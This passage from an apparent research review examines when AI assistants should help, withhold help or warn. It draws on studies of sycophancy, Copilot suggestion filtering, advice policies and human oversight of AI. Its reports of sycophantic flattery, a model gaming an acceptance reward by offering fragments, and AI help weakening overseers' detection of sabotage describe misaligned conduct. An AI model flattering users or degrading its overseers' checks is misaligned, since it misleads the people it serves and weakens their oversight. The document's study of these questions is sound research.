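Experiments that assign people to different assistants avoid some of these problems. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed their behaviour or did not. The affirming version left people 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But people rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

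Whether the affirmed participants were worse off depends on who was at fault, which Cheng and colleagues could not check. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which 804 people responded to invented disputes based on online posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. At least by those readers' standard, the participants preferred advice that misled them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied the instructions given to a single model. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and another had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct and the ordinary version with 60%. In policy discussions with 200 people, the accuracy-first version scored lower for respect, satisfaction and trust. Its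 average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version.

In a separate experiment, 198 people revised their own emails with feedback from the AI. Their writing improved by about the same amount with either version. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy, approval and writing in different tasks, so their results don't show that people dislike an assistant for being right. The accuracy-first version may have had a colder manner. But a company that compared the two versions by satisfaction alone would have seen a large difference that did not appear in the quality of people's writing.

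Return visits have similar problems. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People may also return because they have become less able to manage alone, in which case frequent use would be a sign of harm.

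### Subtracting one forecast from the other

Suppose an assistant estimates that a person has a 70% chance of getting a question right alone and a 75% chance with help. The estimated uplift is +5 points. Suppose also that each estimate has a standard error of 15 points, close to the average error of Chang and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

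√(15² + 15²) ≈ 21 points

The error is about four times the estimated effect. If the error follows a bell curve and the assistant has no other information, the 95% range for the true uplift runs from about −37 to +47 points, and help has a 41% chance of doing harm. To be 95% sure that an estimated gain of 5 points was a true gain, the assistant would need to estimate each chance with a standard error of about 2 points.

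Errors that the two estimates share partly cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. For example, if the assistant thinks a question is easier than it is, it may overestimate the person's chances both with and without help. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to about 9 points and the chance of harm to 30%.

A consistent error in only one of the estimates is worse. The largest gap that Zhou and colleagues found was roughly 14 points. If a simulated user made the assisted outcome look that much better than it was, the estimated gain of 5 points would really be a loss of 9. Unlike random errors, this one would not average out over many cases.

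An assistant can still identify large effects from rough forecasts. If it estimates that a person has a 10% chance of succeeding alone and a 70% chance with help, then with the same standard errors, the chance that help would do harm is less than 1%.

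## Systems that decide when to help

Researchers and companies have built systems that decide case by case whether to offer help, mostly for narrow tasks such as completing code, judging risk or labelling images. Most use some version of the rule that a system should help when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption of interrupting. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) trace this approach to work that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz published in 1999.

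As a formula, the system helps if

estimated T − estimated H > c

where T is the assisted outcome, H is the human-alone baseline and c is the cost of interrupting, all in the same units. Suppose a correct X-ray reading is worth $100 and help raises a doctor's chance of getting it right from 70% to 75%. The expected uplift is $5. If looking at the suggestion takes $3 worth of the doctor's time, the system should show it, but if it takes $8 worth, the system should stay silent. A designer who is averse to harm can also subtract a penalty for spoiled answers. If help spoils 10 readings in every hundred and the penalty is $30 each, the expected gain falls to $2 and the system should stay silent even when the interruption costs only $3.

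Language models do not seem to follow this rule by default, since those that Teo and colleagues tested interrupted 90% of a student's attempts. The systems below do decide whether to help, but most of them replace uplift with something easier to measure because T and H are both hard to estimate.

### Hiding code that programmers would reject

GitHub's coding assistant Copilot suggests completions for a programmer's code. In 2022 it did this whenever the programmer paused, and programmers spent time reading the suggestions and then rejected most of them. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues worked out when a suggestion saves more time than it takes up.

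Let p be the probability that the programmer accepts the suggestion. Showing it costs the time spent waiting for it and checking it. If the programmer accepts it, they only have to edit it, but if they reject it, they still have to write the code themselves. Showing it therefore saves time on average only if

p > (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose a person spends 1 second waiting for a suggestion and 5 seconds checking it. If they accept it, they spend 10 seconds editing it instead of 40 seconds writing their own, which saves 30 seconds. Showing the suggestion therefore saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 6/30, or 20%. The system should hide suggestions below that threshold.

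The researchers could not estimate most of these quantities. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, and they expected writing and editing times to be even harder to predict. They therefore used only p, hiding any suggestion whose p fell below a fixed threshold. Their method, conditional suggestion display from human feedback (CDHF), also tries to decide whether to show a suggestion before Copilot generates it, which saves computing time.

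They trained and tested the model on two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, covering nearly 169,000 suggestions. Its inputs included the code, the suggestion, Copilot's confidence and the programmer's last five responses. For programmers not in the training data, it distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones with an AUC of 0.78.

Programmers had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. One setting of the CDHF filter would have hidden 25% of all suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. The other 9% make up about a fifth of all the suggestions that programmers had accepted.

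This was a replay of old records, so it does not show whether programmers would have worked faster. A higher acceptance rate would not show that either, because hiding suggestions that people are likely to reject raises the rate almost automatically. In live trials reported in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), similar filters in a code editor raised acceptance rates but reduced the share of code that the tool completed.

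Mozannar and colleagues also warn against using acceptance as a reward when choosing which suggestion to show. A programmer is more likely to accept one correct line than a whole function that might contain a mistake, so a system rewarded for acceptance could learn to offer fragments. To test this, they took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used a model that predicts acceptance to score every possible opening portion of each solution. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the highest-scoring portion ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token, which is a word or part of a word. Some of this preference may come from Copilot, whose own suggestions may have been short.

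Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers went back over their sessions and labelled each moment, for example as thinking about the code or looking at documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. Copilot's ordinary records don't include these labels, though a system may be able to infer some of the same information. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a working filter that uses only the programmer's behaviour, not the code or the model's confidence.

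### Advising after the person has answered

Deciding when to help is much easier if the assistant can see what the person would have done without it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) presents a system that waits for the person's own answer before deciding whether to advise.

Participants read a description of a criminal defendant and estimated the probability that the defendant would break the terms of release before trial, by committing another crime or failing to appear in court. An existing algorithm made its own estimate, and a second model, the advising policy, decided whether to show it to the participant. Participants who saw the algorithm's estimate could revise their own.

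Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people. All the defendants in the data had been released, so the outcomes were known. For each prediction, the policy learned whether the algorithm's estimate had been closer to the outcome than the person's. It therefore compared how the AI and the person each performed alone, and did not account for whether the person would follow the advice.

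They then tested it with 1,096 online participants, who each assessed 50 defendants. Different groups received advice under different policies. One was an all-knowing policy that used the real outcomes to show advice exactly when the algorithm was closer than the participant. The linear score in the table is 1 minus the gap between the final prediction and the outcome (0 or 1). The quadratic score squares the gap first, so it penalises large errors more heavily.

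| Advice policy | Correct decisions about whether to advise | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Always, after the person's own answer | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Learned policy | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| All-knowing policy | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 |

On the quadratic score, the learned policy achieved nearly 60% of the all-knowing policy's improvement, compared with about half for constant advice. The gap was wider on the linear score, where the learned policy achieved two-thirds of the improvement and constant advice about a fifth. Participants with the learned policy performed about as well as the algorithm alone, which scored roughly 0.80 on the quadratic score and 0.60 on the linear one. Participants with the all-knowing policy clearly outperformed the algorithm.

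Some of the remaining gap could never be closed, because whether a defendant turns up in court depends partly on events nobody can foresee, and the all-knowing policy was given the outcome in advance. Noti and Chen did not separate the part of the gap due to this advantage from the part a better policy could close.

If every estimate above 30% counts as high risk, participants using the learned policy also missed more of the defendants who broke their terms. They classed 51% of them as low risk, compared with 36% without advice. They did better with defendants who kept to their terms, wrongly classing 23% as high risk, compared with 53% without advice. A court that worried mainly about missing dangerous defendants might prefer no advice.

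Participants were more willing to follow advice when they received less of it, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. When the learned policy showed an estimate that differed from their own, they adopted that exact estimate 74% of the time, compared with 31% under constant advice. Some of this difference may reflect better-chosen advice. But even among participants who received advice at random moments, those who saw it less often followed it more, with a correlation of −0.23 between frequency and acceptance.

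Less frequent advice also preserved some of the participants' own strengths. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, but people working without advice gave zeros in 10.5% of their predictions and were more accurate than usual in those cases. Participants who constantly saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped giving zeros. Those advised under the learned policy still gave zeros in 11% of their first answers, and these were also more accurate than usual.

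The participants were online workers rather than judges, and the system required everyone to answer alone first, which takes time. Withholding advice may also affect people differently from having no AI, because they can infer something from the fact that it was withheld. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who were told when an AI had withheld a prediction. Withholding predictions partly offset the harm inaccurate ones did to treatment decisions, but it increased false negatives. A person's accuracy when they know the AI has withheld a prediction is therefore not quite the same as their accuracy without AI.

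### Staying silent so that people keep listening

Unnecessary advice may make people ignore later advice that would have helped them. Steyvers and Mayer modeled this effect and used the model to plan when an assistant should speak.

The simulated user moves between familiar and unfamiliar situations. Without advice, the user always decides correctly in familiar situations and does so 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI's advice is always right, but the user may ignore it. Each time the advice is redundant, the user's chance of following the next piece falls by 30%, so a user who starts by following all advice has a 17% chance of following the next piece after five redundant ones. The chance rises again when advice prevents a mistake or when the user makes one.

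The assistant can't observe the user's attention, so it estimates attention from whether the situation is familiar and whether each decision was right. It then predicts, several steps ahead, how the user would do with and without advice, and chooses the option that should lead to more correct decisions in the long run. This technique, called a partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way of planning when some relevant facts are hidden.

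In a simulation of 100 decisions, the user decided correctly 91% of the time when the assistant planned when to give advice, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. The planning assistant gave no advice in familiar situations, so the user was still paying attention when an unfamiliar one came along. In a second set of simulations, where the situation changed at random, the user was correct 87% of the time with planned advice, 84% with constant advice and 65% with none.

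In Steyvers and Mayer's model, staying silent was worthwhile only when the user needed almost no help. When they lowered the user's unaided accuracy in familiar situations from 100% to 80%, the best policy was to advise every time.

Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model on real people, although the scarcity effect gives some support to its central assumption. The assumption that advice is never wrong matters more for the question of harm, because it means that following the AI in the simulation can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The assistant therefore withholds advice only to conserve the user's attention. If the AI were sometimes wrong, a user who had learned to attend closely to its advice would also follow more of its mistakes.

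### Capping the rate of harm

Straitouri and colleagues' tool makes an expert choose from a shortlist of answers, which were image labels in their tests. They designed a way to directly limit how many answers the expert gets wrong with the tool but would have gotten right without it. The designer decides how long the list should be rather than when to help, though a list of every possible label gives no help.

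An image classifier scores each label, and the shortlist contains the top-scoring label plus any others that score above a threshold. The designer chooses a maximum rate of counterfactual harm, such as 1% of cases, and the method searches for thresholds that keep the rate within that limit.

To do this without testing the tool on anyone, the method has to assume that a person who would pick the right label from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contained it. Straitouri and colleagues call this counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, the tool can do harm only by leaving out the right label when the person would have picked it without help. The designer can count such cases using people's unaided answers and the shortlists the tool would have shown.

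No experiment can verify this assumption, because a person can answer a question for the first time only once. The researchers therefore also consider a weaker version, interventional monotonicity. Under this version, shortening a list without removing the right label never lowers the share of people who choose correctly. An experiment can test this by showing different lists to different people.

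The weaker assumption gives only a range for the rate of harm. Suppose a person gets 77 of 100 images right alone, and a shortlist would leave out the right label for 5 images, 2 of which the person would have got right. Under the stronger assumption, the rate of harm is exactly 2%. Under the weaker one, it is at least 2%, but it could be higher because the shortlist might also make some right answers wrong while correcting others among the 95 images where it includes the right label. The person gets 20 of those 95 wrong alone. Since the shortlist can't increase the number of errors among them, it can make at most 20 right answers wrong, so the rate of harm is at most 22%. Straitouri and colleagues found that this range was often wide in practice.

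To set the threshold, the method counts the harmful cases in a sample of past answers, adds one imaginary harmful case as a safety margin, and checks that the rate does not exceed the cap. A cap of 1% needs at least 99 past answers, even if none of them was harmful. The guarantee limits the average rate over all cases, not the rate for a particular person or group, so most of the harm could fall on a few people.

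The researchers tested the method on blurred and distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. They had 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had used shortlists. Every shortlist tool did some harm unless it listed all 16 labels. On a set of fairly hard images, a 1% cap on harm ruled out the most accurate version of the tool with each of the five classifiers they tried. The thresholds the method chose usually kept harm within the cap, but were often stricter than necessary because the sample was small.

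The method works because a shortlist simply limits which labels people can choose. If the correct label isn't on the list, they will get the case wrong. A written explanation can also cause errors by persuading someone to change a right answer, but records of people's unaided answers don't show how often that happens.

### Letting the AI decide some cases

Another group of methods changes who makes the decision. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. In learning to defer, developers train a rule that passes a case to a person when the person is more likely than the model to get it right, and the model decides the rest. Such a rule needs estimates of H and A for each case but not of T, because the person and the model never work on the same case together. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) treats assistance as a fundamentally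 different problem because the person makes every decision. Standard learning-to-defer methods also assume that a person's accuracy is fixed. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, point out that it changes with practice and with the help the person receives.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) took into account how people respond to the AI. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had calibrated these estimates against known answers.

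Their method centers on V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly when told that the AI gives the statement a probability x of being true. V(x) estimates the assisted outcome directly, so it already includes the effects of any laziness, bias or misplaced trust. The researchers estimated it from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements. They could then compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy, which is x if the AI answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false".

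At x = 0.5, the AI would be right half the time and people were right 62% of the time, so a person should decide. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI, so the AI should decide. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, not on how the system selects the cases they see.

A second experiment with new participants tested the resulting policies:

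| Who decides | Is the person shown the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The person, in every case | No | 68.9% |
| The person, in every case | Yes | 72.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the person | No | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise the person | Yes | 74.9% |

The AI alone scored 73.3%. When people made every decision, showing them the AI's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability in the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The probability gave people little information about the cases the AI was unsure of, and they no longer saw the cases where its advice was useful.

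People also gained less from confident advice than they could have. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that perfect use of the available information would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Removing people's overconfidence in their own judgement would have added 1.7 points, while correcting how much weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. In an earlier radiology study by two of the same researchers, by contrast, doctors gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

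In this experiment, the AI helped only by giving a single number. The researchers leave open whether an AI that pointed to evidence might have helped more in the uncertain cases. Where a person has to make every decision for legal or ethical reasons, the number alone was still clearly useful.

The researchers also used their estimates of V(x) to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Working alone with web access, Sol scored 86.4%. The best policy would still pass 13.9% of statements to people, but would be less than half a percentage point more accurate than Sol alone. If people saw Sol's probability and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The labels also understate Sol's accuracy. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found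 that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### People checking AI systems

Shi and colleagues studied oversight, where people check AI systems for mistakes or harmful behaviour. They tried both assistance and choosing between answers on a much more varied set of tasks, which included spotting lies, finding hidden sabotage, judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and checking facts. Their 3,957 items came from eight datasets. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

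Without help, these small committees got 62.5% of the items right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. They often failed on different items. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either source had it would have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points more than Sonnet. Either model paired better with the committees than with the other model, because the two models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

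The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason, in random order and without saying which it preferred. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how accurate people were without and with each kind of help:

| Kind of help | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
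|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Divided task (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help were much less likely to be right when the model was wrong. Those items matter most to someone overseeing an AI. With help, the share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Raters without help recognised unsafe detailed plans by AI agents 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the two groups with help.

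Both kinds of help were meant to keep people from copying the model. But when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and one of its alternatives was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time in a lie-detection dataset and 16% of the time in a dataset about which replies people prefer. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of adding their own.

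These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected each group's answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The models that gave help also lacked web search on two datasets where the comparison models had it. On one of those, a set of factual questions, suggested answers were associated with a 26-point drop. Both kinds of help were associated with gains of more than 30 points on a small dataset about bias, so the averages hide large differences between tasks.

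Shi and colleagues then tested rules that used confidence to choose between the human answer and the AI's. For example, one rule took whichever answer had the higher confidence, and another took the human answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, the chosen answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Even that figure overstates the rules' performance, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination.

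The rules failed because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUC was 0.68 for Gemini's confidence and 0.64 for the level of agreement among human raters. A rule based on confidence also gives the system no reason to consult a person when the model is confidently wrong. Letting another language model decide when to use the AI, with written guidance on which kinds of question people tend to answer better, did no better on average than using the AI for everything.

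Agarwal and colleagues had gained 1.6 points over the AI alone with a similar rule. Their statements were all of one kind, and they had tens of thousands of known answers for calibrating the AI's confidence. Shi and colleagues instead fitted each rule to several kinds of task at once. Adjusting the confidence scores made them look better calibrated across the whole collection, but within individual datasets the scores were still off by 14 to 18 points on average.

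### What a chatbot lacks

The systems that improved people's decisions had records of many similar cases with known answers. Noti and Chen could count how often the algorithm had outperformed a person on a given kind of defendant, and Agarwal and colleagues could measure how well people did at each level of the AI's confidence. A chatbot may discuss subjects as unrelated as leases, rashes and spreadsheets, and it rarely has a record of whether its advice worked.

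These systems also had evidence of what people could do alone. Noti and Chen's participants gave their own answer before the system decided whether to advise, and Straitouri and colleagues started from thousands of unaided answers. People usually ask a chatbot a question without giving their own answer, if they have one.

The systems also had few kinds of help to choose from. A system that can only show or hide a number, or lengthen or shorten a list, has few effects to estimate. A chatbot can give a hint, a warning, a draft or a complete solution, and can word each in many ways. Records of one kind of reply may be of little use for predicting the effect of another.

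In most of these experiments, the designers could check whether each decision was right. Of the systems tested on data from real work, Copilot is the closest to a general assistant, because it helps people with many different tasks that have no answer key. Mozannar and colleagues had a formula for the time a suggestion would save, but they could not estimate most of the quantities in it, so they had to rely on whether programmers pressed a key to accept the suggestion.

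## What a general assistant should do when it doubts its own help

Copilot and similar systems decide whether to offer unrequested suggestions, so they can stay silent without refusing anyone. People usually come to a chatbot with a request, so they notice if it holds back.

Suppose a university student has a calculus exam tomorrow. The student tells the assistant that a certain kind of problem is hard, then later pastes one in from an old exam and asks for the full solution. The assistant can solve it correctly, but it estimates, without much confidence, that reading the solution would leave the student worse prepared than working on the problem alone.

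### What each response costs

The assistant could just answer, which is fast, and students can learn from a clear solution. But the high-school students in the trial by Bastani and colleagues did better in practice with GPT-4 and worse in the later exam. Those students had the AI throughout their practice sessions, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of one solution the night before an exam.

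The assistant could answer and add a warning, which should be specific to be useful. For example, it might tell a student that the solution will be easier to follow than to reproduce, and suggest trying a similar problem afterwards without looking at the solution. If the forecast is wrong, the student loses only the few seconds it takes to read the warning. But a student in a hurry can ignore it, and an assistant that puts a warning on every answer may train people to skip them.

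Asking for the student's own attempt would improve the assistant's forecast. If the student has made one sign error in an otherwise correct solution, the assistant only needs to point to the line. If the student has no idea how to begin, they have less to lose by reading the solution. But asking adds an exchange, and a student with nothing to show may feel tested and give up.

A hint leaves more of the work to the student. In the fractions trial, people who asked the AI for hints did about as well later as people who never had it. But they had chosen hints, and someone who wanted an answer and got a hint might react differently. The trial by Bastani and colleagues is better evidence, since a tutor that supported students' own work prevented part of the later loss.

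Declining to give a student the solution helps only if the student then does something better than reading it. The student might work through the problem, but might also ask another chatbot or give up.

Whether the solution to the calculus problem harms the student also depends on how they would use the time it saves. Suppose reading it takes 10 minutes and adds 2 marks to the exam score, while working alone takes 40 minutes and adds 5. On this problem, the solution leaves the student 3 marks worse off. But if they spend the other 30 minutes on a different topic and gain 4 marks there, they finish 1 mark ahead. The assistant can't work this out from the calculus problem, so it would have to ask what else the student needs to revise.

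### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, one of which is "human agency". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

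The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the rule closest to the student's case. If a request conflicts with the user's stated wish to build a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It should not answer a request for help with an unwanted lecture.

The revised Spec also covers people who have asked the model to restrain them. In its example, a user who once told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Placing the order without comment would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would take it too far. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. Much the same applies to a student who said last week "don't give me full solutions" and asks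 for one tonight.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reasoning behind these rules. A model that only follows instructions literally, or tries to win immediate approval, fails people in situations they did not anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond if shown overlooked consequences or given a chance to think, and raise these considerations where appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

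The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) already made as many rules as possible easy for users to override, in order to "avoid being paternalistic".

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, but the two documents are close on this question. The constitution accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. It says Claude should consider people's long-term interests and respect their right to make their own decisions, and it treats failing to help as a real downside.

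Neither document fully settles the student's case. The student mentioned an exam but didn't say they want to get better at calculus. They may want to understand the method, or they may already understand it and want to check an answer. The lava cake case is easier because the user had stated a preference in advance. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict.

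Models also don't always follow their written rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### How models behave when a student insists

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (October 2026), tested ten models on whether their behaviour supports or undermines the people who use them. Of its 809 criteria, 460 describe something a model should do, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as making a value judgement on the user's behalf.

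For each criterion, a language model wrote scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model then played the user for up to six turns, with instructions to push for a failure, for example by mentioning a deadline or objecting to the previous reply. A third model read the conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

After a two-day workshop, the researchers invited specialists to propose criteria for good and bad behaviour, and asked them to support each one with evidence and examples of replies that did and didn't show the behaviour. The researchers took other criteria from existing benchmarks. A language model drafted the final wording, and experts on the project reviewed it.

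Across 48,540 conversations, the models did worst on learning:

| Area | Showed the desirable behaviour | Avoided the undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security (the best area) | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

In one conversation, a simulated university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a finished thesis statement and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, though mainly to make the result more specific. When the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and the whole essay, and introduced the draft as "ready to paste in". It later kept to one rule of academic honesty by refusing to invent citations, but it had already done the student's thinking. Asking for the student's ideas did not prevent this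 because the model stopped asking as soon as the student resisted.

The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, and real students may push less or accept a hint, so the 16.3% figure does not mean that models do harm in five out of six ordinary study sessions. ImpactBench also scores only what the assistant does. No student sat an exam, so the results can't show how much anyone's learning suffered.

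The scoring has weaknesses too. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second on both kinds of criteria. In a check by 19 outside experts, the majority view matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. But when several experts rated the same conversations on four of the criteria, pairs of them agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. The experts probably disagree partly about what good help is, and a better judge would not resolve that.

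ImpactBench and OpenAI's rules can also conflict. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues classify it as harmful to complete a task for a student without any teaching. The Spec allows a model to explain the trade-off and then provide the finished solution if the student chooses it, but a model that did this could still fail a criterion of that kind.

### Whether to act on a forecast of harm

One argument for holding back is that people often misjudge how AI affects them, as the developers in METR's study did. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories, looking for cases where they had handed personal judgements and decisions to the AI. The participants were often unaware that they did this, and expressed dissatisfaction once they saw the analysis. If the student would be just as unhappy to learn how much worse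 off the solution had left them, a good human tutor who foresaw this would at least hesitate to give it, and an assistant that foresaw it and gave the solution anyway has served the student badly.

One argument for the opposing view is that the student has a right to decide. An adult who only needs to pass a compulsory course, and will never use calculus again, may reasonably prefer speed to learning. In another ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user was choosing between two jobs and demanded a definite answer after several conditional ones. GPT-5.6 Terra told the user to turn down the new offer, which counted as a failure because the model had advocated a choice on the user's behalf. But many people would be annoyed if they asked a friend the same question and didn't get an opinion.

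It also matters whose judgement the assistant applies. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality very broadly. This argument is weaker when the assistant appeals to the student's own goal of passing the exam than when it assumes that everyone ought to want to learn.

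The forecast may also be wrong, because an error in either of the two estimates behind it can make a real gain look like a loss. Even a forecast that is usually right can be a bad reason to refuse. Suppose 100 students make the same request, and 60 would lose 5 marks each by reading the solution while 40 would gain 10 each. Any one of them is more likely to lose than gain, but refusing them all would prevent a loss of 300 marks but also a gain of 400. The 40 students would never find out that the refusal had hurt them.

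The objection that adults can choose for themselves doesn't cover a 14-year-old, and ImpactBench gives some reason for concern about teenagers. Models scored higher on average with teenagers than with adults, but 27 points lower on one criterion, offering small steps for the user to try independently. The objection is also weaker if other people will depend on the skill. If the exam were a nursing student's test on drug doses, future patients would have a stake in whether the student could do the calculation alone.

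In some settings, someone else has already decided how much the assistant should help. Under the Model Spec, instructions from the developer of an application outrank those of its users, so a school could set up a tutor that gives only hints. The teacher knows the course and can see the exam results, which gives the school better grounds for restricting help than a general chatbot has. But students can still use another chatbot at home.

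### Whether a warning changes what people do

Disclosure avoids much of this dispute. The assistant could tell the student that the solution might leave them less prepared, offer a hint as an alternative, and then do whatever the student chooses. The student can then decide using both the warning and things the assistant doesn't know, such as how tired they are and what else is on the exam.

The benefit of a warning depends on who heeds it. Suppose the assistant warns the same 100 students, 60 of whom would lose 5 marks by using the solution and 40 of whom would gain 10, and those who heed the warning work alone. If one in ten heeds it regardless of whether the solution would have helped, 6 students avoid losing 5 marks and 4 miss out on 10. The warning then lowers the group's total by 10 marks, because it works like a refusal for a random tenth of the students. If instead 18 of the 60 who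 would lose heed it, and only 2 of the 40 who would gain, the total rises by 70 marks. A warning improves on the assistant's own forecast only if the students can tell which group they are in.

The existing evidence doesn't show whether they can. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people disliked what they learned about their reliance, but people may dislike a habit without changing it, and the study concerned personal questions, not coursework. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment suggests that people make some use of information about an answer's reliability, but the student's solution is correct, and the warning is about how reading it will affect the student.

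A trial could test this by randomly assigning students who ask for a full solution to receive it immediately, to receive it with a specific warning, or to see the same warning and choose between a solution and a hint. A test the next day, without AI, would show whether the warning had changed their results as well as their choices. The trial would need to run for several weeks, because a warning that works the first time may have no effect by the twentieth.

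If warnings turned out to have no effect, developers would still have a reason to include them, since an adult who ignores a clear warning has made an informed choice. But they could no longer rely on warnings to prevent the harm. They would have to decide whether the assistant should give hints first by default and the full solution to anyone who asks again.

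## How a model could be trained to forecast its own effect

An assistant that warns a student about a solution or withholds it is acting on a forecast of uplift, which is how much better or worse the student will do with its help than without it. Ordinary training gives a language model little feedback on that forecast, because the data rarely include how the person would have done without the model. A developer would have to collect that information deliberately.

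### Withhold, record, fit and score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record what the assistant knows about the task and the person, then withhold help in a randomly chosen share of cases.
2. Record how every case turned out, with help or without it.
3. Fit a forecast of the unaided result (H) to the cases without help and a forecast of the assisted result (T) to the cases with it, or fit the difference directly.
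4. Score the forecasts by a rule under which honest probabilities do best, and train the model on that score.

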